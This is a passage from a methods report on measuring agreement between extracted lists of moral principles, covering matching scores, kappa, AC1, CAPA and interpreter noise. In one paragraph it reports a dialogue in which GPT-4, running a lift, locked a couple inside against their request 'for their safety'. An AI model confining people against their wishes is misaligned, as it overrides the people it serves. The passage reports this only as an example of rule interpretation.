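Splitting lowers the score more under a stricter definition of a match. Zhang and colleagues reject a generated criterion that is much broader or vaguer than the human one, and accept it only if it would pass and fail essentially the same answers. Under that rule, Y1 matches neither X1 nor X2, and F1 falls to 0.40. The rule makes sense for grading rubrics, where a vague criterion may let bad answers through, but under it two extraction runs would count as disagreeing about honesty when they only divided it up differently.

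One remedy is to split compound principles before matching. This works for principles joined by "and", such as Y1, but not for those with exceptions. In the promise example, cutting A at "unless" leaves "Breaking a promise is wrong", which gives the same verdicts as D.

Another approach is to compare each principle with the whole of the other list. Skalnes and colleagues use a model to check whether the whole generated rubric contains each expert criterion. Applied in both directions, this kind of check should match Y1 to list X when X1 and X2 are both present, but not when X2 is deleted. Unlike a single score, it also shows which principle was not matched.

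### Repetition

Repetition within a list causes a different problem, because it changes the score without changing the list's content. Suppose one run returns "Keep your promises" and "Do not steal", and the other returns "Keep your promises" and "Prevent serious harm". If identical principles score 1 and unrelated ones 0, both methods give an F1 of 0.50. Now suppose the first run adds three paraphrases of its promise rule, each scoring 1 with the original. The best-match F1 rises to 0.62, because four of the five principles now have a match. The one-to-one F1 falls to 0.29, because three more principles are unmatched.

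RubricRAG lowered the share of missed criteria from 56% to 41% at a threshold of 0.2, but raised redundancy from 13% to 17%. Dhole and Agichtein found that the model often wrote one criterion rewarding a piece of advice and another penalising its absence. They suggest merging such criteria afterwards.

### Rating the lists as wholes

*Feedback-to-Rubrics* (Yoshida, Kuroki et al., 2026) compares whole rubrics without using pairwise scores. Its method infers a rubric from reviewers' comments on documents, then refines it by using it to predict comments and correcting the mistakes. A language model then compares the learned rubric with a reference rubric and rates recall and precision from 0 to 10. Under the prompt's instructions, criteria need no one-to-one counterparts, and the model should ignore differences in wording, ordering or granularity when the underlying concern is the same. A model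 that followed these instructions would rate X and Y close to 10 on both recall and precision.

Across six expert domains, refinement raised recall by an average of 1.17 points and lowered precision by 0.19. The changes varied a lot by domain, with recall rising 3.80 points in health and precision falling 1.06 in cybersecurity. These figures compare one version of a rubric with the next, so they don't show how close either version was to the reference.

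Whole-list ratings handle splitting and repetition better in principle, but they are hard to check. A rating of 7 comes with a brief explanation but no record of which principles correspond, and a model reading two lists of ten could overlook a single "unless". In discussing reviewers' comments, Yoshida and colleagues themselves argue that comparing items one to one makes a model's judgments more reliable. The instruction to ignore granularity is also risky for moral rules. A model might treat "Do not lie" and "Do not lie to friends" as the same concern at two levels of detail, but only the first forbids lying to a stranger.

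### Weight and order

Suppose two runs both return "Keep your promises" and "Prevent serious harm", but in opposite orders, and the order expresses priority. Precision, recall and F1 are all 1, under both best matches and one-to-one assignment. Yet the lists give different verdicts on case 6 in the promise example, where breaking a promise prevents serious harm and the promisee has not agreed. The act is wrong if promises come first, as it is under D, but permissible if preventing harm comes first, as it is under A.

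Matching scores ignore priority by design. Dhole and Agichtein wanted a measure that treats a rubric as a set, so reordering the criteria leaves the score unchanged. Their rubrics assign points to each criterion. In one physician's rubric for a woman in labour at a rural health post, advice to arrange immediate transport earns 10 points and advice on helping a slow labour along earns 7. But the model that scores similarity receives only the text of the criteria, so swapping these points would not change the score. Skalnes and colleagues deliberately leave points out so that they can measure whether two rubrics cover the same concepts separately from whether they give those concepts the same importance. This separation is sensible as long as importance is measured too.

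*Scalable Identification and Prioritization of Requisition-Specific Personal Competencies Using Large Language Models* (2026) matches a model's list of the personal qualities that a job requires one to one with an expert's list, then compares the priority ratings within each matched pair. Moral principles usually come without ratings, but one could count how often two principles found in both lists appear in the same order. Short lists give little evidence either way, since two principles will be in the same order half the time by chance.

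The order may also be unrelated to priority. Inverse Constitutional AI ranks principles by hits minus misses, so a principle that settles many easy cases can rank above one that ought to take priority when the two conflict. In that case, neither list shows which principle should take priority, and the interpreter has to choose. A probe case in which the two principles conflict, such as case 6, would reveal which one it puts first.

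## Comparing the verdicts two sets give on new cases

Comparing the verdicts two principle sets give on the same cases avoids the problem of matching the principles in one set to those in the other. If one set splits a principle that the other states whole, or repeats a rule, the score changes only if a verdict does. The score also reflects how each set ranks its principles, because the ranking decides cases where two principles conflict. But the score depends on which cases the evaluator picks and how they count the verdicts.

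### The procedure

1. Choose the probe cases before seeing any verdicts on them, and leave out every case that either extraction run used. Nobody needs to know the right verdict on a probe, because the comparison is only between the two sets. This makes probes cheap, and a language model can write hundreds.
2. Fix one interpreter, one prompt and a list of allowed answers, such as "wrong", "permissible" and "does not apply".
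3. Give the interpreter the first set and one case, and record the verdict. Then do the same with the second set in a fresh conversation, since an interpreter that sees both sets might adjust one verdict to fit the other.
4. If the cases are choices between two options, present them in both orders. Clifford and colleagues swap the two answers in their data in this way to reduce the effect of position.
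5. Count how often each combination of verdicts occurs, then compute the score.

The simplest score is behavioural agreement, the share of new cases on which the two sets give the same verdict. Interpreters make errors of their own, so even two sets with the same content will rarely reach 100%.

### Why the original verdicts make poor probes

The cases used in the extraction are poor probes because the procedure selected both sets to fit the verdicts on those cases. The four sets in the promise example, for instance, differ only on the three cases without a verdict. Any two sets that each reproduce 90% of a collection of two-way verdicts must agree on at least 80% of it, whatever their principles are.

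Principles fit the data that produced them better than they fit new data. Clifford and colleagues combined greedily selected principles by majority vote, which reproduced 69.5% of the training verdicts but only 60.7% of new ones. In a comparison of selection methods, greedy selection did better on the training data than ranking principles by hits minus misses (70.5% versus 66.8%) but slightly worse on new data (61.5% versus 62.7%). The drop was smaller when a language model applied the principles (from 66.4% to 64.5%), probably because the model's own judgment also influenced its verdicts.

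Individual principles can do much worse. In the run with DeepSeek v3.1 Chat on AlpacaEval, the thirty selected principles were right on average 88% of the time when they applied to a training comparison and 59% of the time when they applied to a new one. At least half of the thirty did not apply to any of the 128 new comparisons, so the new comparisons could not show whether another list disagreed with those principles.

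Held-out verdicts from the same collection avoid the selection problem, but they usually have the same gaps. For example, if consent and the prevention of serious harm always coincide in the collection, A and C will probably still look identical. An evaluator should therefore add probes with new combinations of the features the principles mention, by writing them from scratch or editing existing cases.

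### When a set does not apply

So far, we have counted an act in the promise example as permissible if the rule does not forbid it. An interpreter could instead answer "does not apply" to the four acts that break no promise. If we leave those cases out, A and C agree on two of four cases (50%) instead of six of eight (75%).

The treatment matters even more when one set covers topics the other does not. Suppose there are 100 probes. Both sets apply to 20 of them and agree on 12. Neither set applies to 60. Only one set applies to the remaining 20, where it condemns 15 acts and permits 5.

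| Treatment of "does not apply" | Matching verdicts | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leave out probes unless at least one set applies | 12 of 40 | 30% |
| Leave out probes unless both sets apply | 12 of 20 | 60% |
| Count it as a third verdict | 72 of 100 | 72% |
| Count it as "permissible" | 77 of 100 | 77% |

If none of a set's principles apply to a new case, counting the result as "permissible" treats a rule about promises as permission to steal. Counting it as a third verdict avoids that, but two sets about promises would then agree perfectly on a thousand cases about theft, because neither set applies to them. Comparing only the cases to which both sets apply hides any difference in how many cases each set covers.

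An evaluator can report agreement between two principle sets as two numbers, which works better than one. Clifford and colleagues use two numbers to compare how two models apply the same principle: how often the models agree on whether it applies and, for comparisons where both models apply it, how often they agree on which answer it favours.

*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) combines the two kinds of information in a toolkit that measures which traits people favour in AI answers, such as politeness or length. The toolkit multiplies a chance-corrected agreement score by the trait's "relevance", the share of comparisons in which the trait distinguishes the two answers. Without this weighting, being more offensive ranked as the most encouraged trait in data from Chatbot Arena, with a score of 0.74, although it was relevant in only 70 of 10,000 comparisons. The weighting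 reduced its score to 0.005. Weighting by relevance is sensible when ranking traits by how much of a dataset they explain, but it is less suitable for moral rules, because a rule about killing may rarely apply and still matter more than all the others.

An agreement rate also needs a stated denominator. One measure in the toolkit's code divides the number of matches by the number of comparisons in which both votes pick a side, and another divides it by the total number of votes.

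### Cohen's kappa

Agreement can be high simply because both sets permit nearly everything. Suppose each set condemns 5 of 100 cases, with no case in common. They disagree on those 10 cases and agree on the other 90.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},\qquad p_e=w_1w_2+(1-w_1)(1-w_2)$$

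Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the shares of cases that each set condemns. The expected agreement $p_e$ is the agreement two sets would reach if they condemned cases at those rates but independently of each other. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level and negative for agreement below it.

On the eight-case grid, A and C each condemn two cases, so $p_e$ is 0.25² + 0.75² = 0.625. They agree on 75% of cases, which gives a kappa of 0.125 / 0.375 = 0.33. A and D also agree on 75%, but D condemns four cases, so $p_e$ and kappa are both 0.50. For the two sets that condemn different cases, $p_e$ is 0.905 and kappa is about −0.05.

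When both sets condemn equally often, kappa equals the probability of copying in a simple model, as Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*. In this model, one judge sometimes copies the other's verdict and otherwise condemns at random, at the same rate as the other judge. A and C agree about as often as they would if C copied A's verdict on a third of the cases and condemned a random quarter of the rest.

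If two sets condemn cases at different rates, kappa cannot reach 1. A condemns two cases and D condemns four, so they must differ on at least two cases, and the highest possible kappa is 0.50. A and D reach this maximum because D condemns everything that A condemns. They differ only in that D is stricter, which a kappa of 0.50 alone doesn't show.

### Objections to kappa

A common objection to kappa is that it depends heavily on how often the sets condemn. If two sets agree on 90 of 100 cases, kappa is 0.80 when each condemns 50, 0.44 when each condemns 10, and −0.05 when each condemns 5. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* compares several measures on similarly lopsided data and also finds a negative kappa alongside high agreement.

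*Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* describes another objection to kappa, which is that it assumes raters are always guessing. Two raters may use one category for most cases because most cases belong there, and kappa gives them no credit for recognising this. The objection seems even stronger for principle sets, since a careful interpreter applying a clear rule hardly guesses at all.

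Kappa also fails when one set gives the same verdict on every probe. It is then 0 however often the other set agrees, or undefined if both sets always give that verdict. Findeis and colleagues had this problem in *Feedback Forensics*, where one set of annotations always picked the answer stored in the same position. They fixed expected agreement at 50%, which makes kappa twice the agreement minus 1. This suits a choice between two answers in random order, where the position of an answer has no meaning, but it suits moral verdicts less well because "wrong" is usually the rarer verdict.

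The best-known alternative is AC1, by the statistician Kilem Gwet. It uses the same formula as kappa but calculates expected agreement differently. With two possible verdicts, expected agreement is 2*w*(1 − *w*), where *w* is the average share of cases that the two sets condemn. This is small when condemnation is rare, so AC1 stays close to the observed agreement. That removes the paradox but brings back the original problem, since two sets that condemn entirely different acts get an AC1 of 0.89 when *w* is 0.05.

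A simpler measure is the overlap in condemnations, which is the number of cases both sets condemn divided by the number that at least one condemns. This is the Jaccard similarity from the comparison of shared words, applied to condemned cases. It does not correct for chance, but adding cases that both sets permit does not change it.

| | A and C | A and D | Different 5 of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
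| Both condemn | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Only the first condemns | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Only the second condemns | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Neither condemns | 5 | 4 | 90 |
| Agreement | 75% | 75% | 90% |
| Kappa | 0.33 | 0.50 | −0.05 |
| AC1 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Overlap in condemnations | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

A is closer to D by kappa but closer to C by AC1. Kappa equals the overlap for both pairs only by coincidence in this grid. Anyone who publishes a single coefficient should therefore also give the four counts, so that readers can compute the others. The counts also show that D is stricter than A, while A and C each condemn something the other permits.

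### The mix of probes

Changing the mix of probes can change the score even if the principles and the interpreter stay the same. Half the cases in the grid involve a broken promise, far more than in most collections. Suppose instead that only 5% of the probes involve one, spread evenly over the four such cases. A and C disagree only on cases 6 and 7, which would then make up 2.5% of the probes, so they would agree on 97.5%.

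| Probes with a broken promise | Agreement of A and C | Kappa | Overlap in condemnations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 97.5% | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 75% | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 100% | 50% | 0.00 | 0.33 |

Kappa does not solve this problem. It rises as broken promises become rarer, because both sets then separate a few broken promises from many other acts. The overlap stays the same here, but it depends on which broken promises the probes contain. If 85% of the broken promises are ordinary ones like case 5 and the other three cases make up 5% each, the overlap rises to 0.89.

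Probes meant to predict how often two sets will give different verdicts in use should resemble the cases that will come up. By that standard, 97.5% is a fair figure for A and C, and someone who rarely deals with promises could reasonably treat the two as interchangeable. Probes meant to show whether the sets contain different rules are better concentrated on cases where the rules could conflict.

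One sample can measure both overall disagreement and disagreement on each kind of case, if the evaluator draws enough probes of each kind and records the kinds separately. A and C disagree on half of the broken promises in the grid. If broken promises are 5% of the cases in use, overall disagreement is 0.5 × 5% = 2.5%. The evaluator can report the 50% disagreement on broken promises alongside this average.

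### How many probes are enough

If two sets disagree on a share *d* of all cases, the probability that *n* random probes show no disagreement is (1 − *d*)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one disagreement, we need

$$n\ \ge\ \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-d)}$$

This comes to 59 probes for a disagreement rate of 5% and 299 for a rate of 1%. For A and C, it takes 119 probes if 5% involve a broken promise but only 5 if all do, so choosing relevant probes can take far less effort than drawing a larger sample.

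If 200 random probes show no disagreement, the true disagreement rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, at the same level of confidence. At that rate, the two sets would give different verdicts on about 15,000 of every million cases.

To estimate the agreement rate itself, the usual 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where *p* is the observed agreement. With 200 probes and 90% agreement, the margin is about 4 points either way. Halving it takes four times as many probes. The formula breaks down near 100%, where it gives a margin of zero for 200 matches out of 200. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) warns that some methods of computing such intervals give narrow but inaccurate ones. All these calculations also assume independent probes, so ten versions of one story about a broken promise provide less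 information than ten separate stories.

Estimating kappa takes larger samples than estimating agreement. Klein and colleagues simulated pairs of judges with a true kappa of 0.5 and found that the 95% interval was about 0.2 wide even with 400 cases. They recommend at least 1,000. They were studying image recognition and applied kappa to whether two judges were right or wrong on the same images, but the statistics are the same. When they computed intervals for a well-known comparison of 52 image models with people, every model's interval overlapped with its neighbours'.

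The intervals for kappa come from bootstrapping. A program draws a new sample of the same size from the existing cases, allowing repeats, and recomputes kappa. It does this thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. This is easy to do for two principle sets and requires no further verdicts. It can give values that are too low when one verdict, such as condemnation, is very rare, because some new samples will contain no condemnations by one of the sets, which makes kappa zero.

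### Correcting for shared accuracy

Two sets may agree on the probes simply because both match people's verdicts well. Two sets that are each right on 90% of two-way cases would agree on 82% even if their errors were unrelated. If people have also judged the probes, error consistency can correct for this by applying kappa to whether each judge was right or wrong on each case. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) uses this measure to compare image-recognition systems with people.

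Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, extended the idea to language models. Their measure, CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement), uses the same formula as kappa but computes the expected agreement from accuracy:

$$p_e=a_1a_2+\frac{(1-a_1)(1-a_2)}{k-1}$$

Here $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct answer, and *k* is the number of options. If only verdicts are available, without probabilities, $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the models' accuracies. The division by *k* − 1 reflects the assumption that unrelated errors spread evenly over the wrong options.

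An example from *What if I ask in alia lingua?* (2025) shows how the measures differ. Two raters answer six questions, each with three possible answers. Both get the first five right, then choose different wrong answers to the sixth. Error consistency is 1 because they fail on the same question. Cohen's kappa is 0.71. CAPA is 0.43 because it discounts the correct answers they share and counts their different errors as a disagreement.

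With only two possible verdicts and no probabilities, CAPA reduces to error consistency. It could then be used to compare the two equally accurate lists that Clifford and colleagues extracted from PRISM. If the lists' errors were unrelated, they would agree on about 55% of cases. If they agreed on 80%, CAPA would be 0.55, and they would share many of their errors.

CAPA requires correct answers, which is a serious limitation for moral cases. People's verdicts can be used instead, but "accuracy" then means only matching those people's verdicts. In the promise example, CAPA cannot distinguish any of the sets. Every set is fully accurate on the five cases with observed verdicts, so the expected agreement is 1 and the score is undefined. The other three cases have no verdicts to score against.

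CAPA can also use the probabilities that an interpreter gives to each verdict. Suppose it gives "wrong" a probability of 51% under one set and 49% under the other. The more likely verdicts are opposite, though the sets hardly differ on this case. CAPA uses the probability that a verdict drawn at random under one set would match one drawn under the other, which is about 50%. But each set would also get about 50% when compared with itself, so a low score may come from the interpreter's uncertainty rather than a disagreement between the sets.

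*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) introduces a stricter measure, which leaves out questions that both models get right and counts only matches on the same wrong answer. After correction for chance, its rankings of model pairs were close to CAPA's on eight benchmarks, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.98. The choice between the two measures therefore makes little difference for finding the most similar pair.

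Goel and colleagues used CAPA to show that language models make more similar errors as they become more capable. If this also holds for moral judgment, two recent models may extract sets of principles that agree because the models share the same habits. High agreement would then be weaker evidence that the verdicts support those principles.

### Correlating graded scores

The interpreter can rate how wrong each act is, say from 0 to 10, instead of giving a verdict, and the evaluator can correlate the ratings under the two sets. Ratings keep information that a plain verdict loses, such as the difference between a minor wrong and a grave one. Spearman's rank correlation compares only the order of the cases, while Pearson's correlation also uses the distances between ratings.

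Tennenholtz and colleagues also used a rank correlation to check their model's texts about films. A separate model ranked films based on a text, and they compared its ranking with a reference ranking. The correlation was between 0.76 and 0.96 for 21 of the 24 writing tasks, but between 0.46 and 0.48 for the other three, which involved comparing a film with its nearest neighbours. The cosine similarity for those three was still between 0.77 and 0.83, so it largely missed a weakness that the rankings revealed.

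However, correlation does not reflect differences in strictness between sets. Suppose a strict set gives five acts ratings of 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10, and a lenient one gives them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The correlation is perfect, but if a rating above 5 means "wrong", all five acts are wrong under the strict set and none are under the lenient one.

Spearman's correlation can also hide disagreements near the line between wrong and permissible. Suppose two sets rank ten acts from worst to least bad, and the rankings are identical except that the fifth and sixth acts are swapped. If each set counts its top five as wrong, the correlation is 0.99, yet the sets give opposite verdicts on two of the ten acts. The problem is worse when the cases vary widely in severity, because almost any two sets will rate murder as worse than lateness, and a few such contrasts can push the correlation close to 1.

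Graded scores are therefore most useful alongside verdicts. The average difference between the two sets' scores shows whether one set is stricter, and cases with scores near the cutoff between verdicts are good candidates for further testing.

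## How much of the agreement comes from the interpreter

A list of principles has to be interpreted to produce verdicts, so behavioural agreement between two lists depends on the interpreter as well as the lists. The score can be too low, even for identical lists, if the interpreter is inconsistent, and too high if it relies on its own opinions instead of the lists.

### Discoverer, annotator and executor

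Clifford and colleagues divide the work into three roles. The discoverer proposes the principles, so it is the extractor in this report's terms. The annotator takes one principle and one pair of answers, and records which answer the principle favours or that it does not apply. The executor makes the final choice. The interpreter covers the roles of both annotator and executor.

The experiment ran the procedure with six language models on three datasets (AlpacaEval, PRISM and Chatbot Arena), giving 18 combinations. Each combination produced a list of 30 principles, and five executors applied the list to new comparisons. One executor was a language model that read the whole list and picked an answer. The other four used only the annotator's votes. Majority vote chose the answer with the most votes, while priority vote followed whichever applicable principle was most accurate on the training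 data. The last two, a single decision tree and a collection of trees built with LightGBM, learned from the training data how to combine the votes.

Clifford and colleagues also tested refined principles. They discarded weak candidates early. For a middling principle, they showed the extractor some comparisons that the principle got right and some it got wrong, and asked for a more precise version. The table gives the share of new comparisons on which two executors made the same choice, averaged over the 18 combinations.

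| Executors | Original principles | Refined principles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model judge and majority vote | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Model judge and priority vote | 71.0% | 75.2% |
| Model judge and LightGBM | 72.8% | 76.5% |
| Model judge and decision tree | 67.3% | 74.8% |
| Majority vote and priority vote | 83.4% | 85.7% |
| Priority vote and decision tree | 83.6% | 95.5% |

Guessing would give about 50% agreement. Replacing the model judge with a majority vote, while keeping the original principles, reversed the choice on more than a quarter of comparisons.

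Some of this disagreement probably comes from comparisons that the list doesn't cover. If no principle applies, or the votes are tied, the first answer wins by default, which matches the judge's choice only about half the time. Refinement made such gaps rarer. On Chatbot Arena, the average principle from DeepSeek v3.1 Chat applied to 25% of new comparisons before refinement and 55% after. The rise from 73.4% to 78.4% may therefore come as much from wider coverage as from clearer wording.

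The decision tree behaves much like the priority vote because a small tree can't reproduce a majority vote over many principles and has to rely on a few of them in a fixed order. Clifford and colleagues prove that a tree needs at least $2^{(d-1)/2}$ end points to reproduce a majority vote over an odd number *d* of principles, which is 16,384 for 29 principles.

### When principles conflict

An executor also has to settle conflicts between principles. The two invented lists used earlier to compare matching methods show how much this can matter. List X contains "Keep your promises", "Do not lie" and "Prevent serious harm". List Y contains "Keep your word and tell the truth" and "Protect people from grave harm". Suppose somebody breaks a promise, and lies about the reason, in order to prevent serious harm.

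| Rule for conflicts | X | Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority vote | wrong (2 to 1) | tie |
| The first principle listed decides | wrong | wrong |
| Preventing harm comes first | permissible | permissible |
| Violating any principle makes an act wrong | wrong | wrong |

Under a majority vote, the lists give different verdicts only because one run split a principle that the other kept whole. They give the same verdict under each of the other rules, though which verdict depends on the rule.

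If a language model isn't told how to resolve conflicts between principles, it has to decide for itself and may do so differently from case to case. An evaluator can limit this variation by stating in the prompt which principles take priority. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) compares principles for AI systems with laws, and notes that legal systems use such rankings. In the United States, for example, federal law takes precedence over conflicting state law.

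Even when principles are ranked, a verdict can depend on how the interpreter reads them. He et al. describe a dialogue in which GPT-4 controlled a lift under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which are explicitly ranked, with preventing harm to humans first. During a lockdown for a deadly virus, a couple asked to go to the lobby. GPT-4 locked them in the lift for their safety, then released them later because continued confinement might do more harm than good. The top-ranked law stayed the same, but GPT-4's reading of "harm" changed.

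A priority rule may also add content that neither list had. An evaluator who doesn't know which order the lists imply can try several. Agreement under every plausible order is good evidence that the lists themselves agree, but agreement under only one may come from the rule the evaluator added.

### Different models, same principle

Even a single principle can get different verdicts from different models. Clifford and colleagues took ten unrefined principles from each of the six extractors and had all six models act as annotators for all 60. Two models agreed on whether a principle applied 82.8% of the time. When both thought it applied, they agreed on which answer it favoured 72.2% of the time. (The paper's list of contributions gives 73.0% for this, which is actually the figure for refined principles.)

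These numbers should be compared with a repeat baseline, which is how often one interpreter agrees with itself when it applies the same principles twice. Here the baseline was 87.0% for whether a principle applied and 80.5% for which answer it favoured. On the second question, models disagreed with each other on 27.8% of votes and with themselves on 19.5%. Clifford and colleagues conclude that a substantial portion of the disagreement between models reflects real differences in how they interpret the text. Subtracting the second rate from the first puts that portion at about 30% of the disagreement, and the rest is the amount a single model shows when run twice.

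GPT-5.4-nano, a weak model, accounts for much of the gap. The five pairs that include it agreed on an average of 66% of votes, while the other ten averaged 75%. But GPT-5.4-nano may also be less consistent with itself, so a fair comparison would need a separate baseline for each model.

Small numerical differences between runs could help explain why self-agreement was only 80.5%, even though Clifford and colleagues set the temperature to 0, which removes deliberate randomness from a model's output. These differences can still tip a close choice, and the prompt must have forced many close choices about narrow rules, because it told annotators to be decisive and to answer "None" only if a rule truly could not apply. Repeatability also varies widely between models. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), seven models graded answers twice at temperature 0.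 The two grades matched between 64% and 98% of the time, depending on the model and the dataset. The lowest figures came from a ten-point scale, which makes exact matches harder.

The closest evidence on moral rules comes from He and colleagues. They adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's principles for its Claude models, including rules about liberty, discrimination and harm. Five models judged whether chatbot answers in 1,000 real conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. For a rule about universal equality and fair treatment, this happened in over 85% of them.

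Those figures sound worse than the ones from Clifford and colleagues, but the standard is stricter, since one dissenter out of five is enough to count as a split. If five models choose between two verdicts and split on half of the cases, an average pair agrees on 70% to 80% of all cases. Some of the dissent is presumably also noise.

Part of the disagreement comes from how broadly a model reads a rule. "Harm" might mean only physical harm, or it might include damage to someone's feelings or reputation. He and colleagues looked at cases where a broad and a narrow reading give opposite verdicts, and checked which reading each of five models chose without instructions. All five leaned towards broad readings overall, but most read the rule about being ethical and avoiding toxicity, racism and sexism narrowly.

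*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes a related problem, in which a model applying a rubric has to decide what terms such as "legitimate viewpoints" mean, although political traditions understand them differently.

Instructions on how to read a rule can reduce disagreement. He and colleagues took the five rules with the most disagreement and tried twelve instructions modelled on principles of legal interpretation. For all five rules, disagreement was at or near its highest when the models had no instruction, though which instructions helped depended on the rule. The conventions used for the promise example, such as treating "grave" as meaning "serious", serve the same purpose. They also add content, so any agreement they produce comes from the lists and conventions together.

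The rest of the prompt can also affect how a model applies criteria. Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026) had five models write grading criteria and apply them with and without scored examples in the prompt. Nine of the twenty figures they report for agreement between the two conditions are below 70%, and the lowest is 41%, for GPT-4o-mini on biomedical summaries, although *Learning to Judge* describes agreement as typically 70% to 90%. Comparing two lists under slightly different prompts could therefore produce a lot of disagreement that isn't caused by differences between the lists.

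### An interpreter with its own opinions

The opposite error, in which the interpreter makes different lists seem to agree, is harder to notice. Findeis and colleagues had GPT-4o choose between AlpacaEval answers, once with extracted principles and once with only a standard request to pick the better answer. On the ordinary preferences, it matched people's choices about equally often either way. The principles may therefore have had little effect, although equal accuracy doesn't prove that the choices were the same. If they did have little effect, two quite different lists could show high agreement on this data because GPT-4o applied both.

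The flipped preferences show that GPT-4o can follow principles that contradict its default judgments. Its agreement with those preferences rose from 27% without principles to 66% with principles extracted from them. GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same principles, so it would be a poor interpreter for comparing lists of unusual principles.

The results from Clifford and colleagues also suggest that judges rely on preferences that aren't in the principles. With GPT-5.4-nano on PRISM, the model judge matched 69.3% of people's choices, while a majority vote over the same principles matched only 59.0%. The judge may have combined the principles more sensibly, or it may have used other preferences about what makes a good answer. The second explanation is possible because the prompt asked which response was "better overall" based on the principles.

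More recent work shows that LLM judges do respond to written rules. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) had five models decide whether an AI agent's actions were safe under a written policy. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed between 32% and 71% of the verdicts, depending on the model. Of the 516 changes, 515 went from "unsafe" to "safe", as expected under a more lenient policy.

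Judges can follow bad criteria even when doing so makes them less accurate. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of grading rubrics, cites an experiment in which poorly generated rubrics lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on a benchmark from 55.6% to 42.9%. If GPT-4o had ignored the rubrics, its accuracy would have stayed at 55.6%.

An evaluator can test how much the interpreter contributes to the agreement by running it on the same probes with an empty set of principles. If the verdicts barely change, the interpreter may be ignoring the principles, or the principles may happen to support the verdicts it gives without them.

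A reversed set distinguishes these two explanations. Reversing A from the promise example gives "Breaking a promise is permissible unless it prevents serious harm." An interpreter that follows the text should reverse its verdicts on all four broken promises in the grid. Its verdicts on the other four acts should stay the same because neither rule applies to them. Only cases that the principles cover are therefore useful for this test.

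Reversal is a harsh test for moral principles, since a model's safety training may stop it from applying a repugnant rule even if it can interpret the rule correctly. Replacing A with C is a milder test that changes the exception from harm to consent and should reverse only the verdicts on cases 6 and 7.

### Excess disagreement

To correct for noise, we can subtract the disagreement that an interpreter shows when it applies one list twice. Let *D*(*X*, *Y*) be the share of probes on which a run with list *X* and a run with list *Y* give different verdicts. Excess disagreement is then

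$$E=D(X,Y)-\frac{D(X,X)+D(Y,Y)}{2}$$

where *D*(*X*, *X*) compares two separate runs with the same list. Averaging the baselines for both lists matters because one list may be vaguer than the other and so produce less consistent verdicts.

Here is an invented example with two interpreters, M and N, and 200 probes that both lists cover:

| Disagreement | M | N |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X applied twice | 10% | 4% |
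| Y applied twice | 14% | 4% |
| X and Y | 22% | 5% |
| X and the empty set | 31% | 5% |
| X and X reversed | 80% | 9% |

Excess disagreement is 22 − 12 = 10 percentage points under M and 5 − 4 = 1 point under N. N's 95% agreement is weak evidence that the lists say the same thing, because N gives nearly the same verdicts with no principles, and even with the principles reversed. M is noisier, but its verdicts depend on the text of the principles, so its 10 points are more informative.

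Excess disagreement has a simple interpretation if runs are independent. Suppose the interpreter condemns a particular act with probability $q_X$ under *X* and $q_Y$ under *Y*. Two runs with *X* differ with probability $2q_X(1-q_X)$, and likewise for *Y*. A run with *X* and a run with *Y* differ with probability $q_X(1-q_Y)+q_Y(1-q_X)$. Subtracting the average of the first two from the third leaves

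$$(q_X-q_Y)^2$$

*E* is the average of this quantity over the probes. Its expected value is therefore zero if the interpreter treats the lists alike on every case, however noisy the interpreter is, and *E* can be negative only through sampling error.

The square also means that noise makes *E* smaller than the share of cases on which the lists really call for opposite verdicts. If every verdict has the same chance of being a slip, that share is *E*/(1 − 2*r*), where *r* is the disagreement between repeated runs. For M, it is 0.10/0.76, or about 13% of the probes.

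The same calculation works for two models that apply one principle. With the figures from Clifford and colleagues, it gives 0.083/0.61, or about 14% of comparisons. But slips are probably more common on close calls. If the models never slipped on comparisons where they read the principle in opposite ways, the figure would be 8%.

Kim and colleagues show that raw agreement can be misleading. They reversed a grading scale so that 1, rather than 5, meant excellent, then converted the grades back. With the scale unchanged, GPT-5.4 repeated its own grade on 86% of summaries and Gemma-4-31B on 98%. Across the two scales, GPT-5.4 gave the same grade to 82% of summaries and Gemma to 81%. Reversing the scale therefore lowered agreement by about 4 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and about 17 for Gemma, even though their agreement across scales was nearly equal.

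### Rewording the list and changing the interpreter

Repeating a run with the same text cannot show how much the verdicts depend on phrasing. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) makes this point about scoring instructions, noting that repeats at a fixed prompt measure only the noise in a model's output. Two extraction runs nearly always phrase their principles differently, so a fair baseline should include reworded principles.

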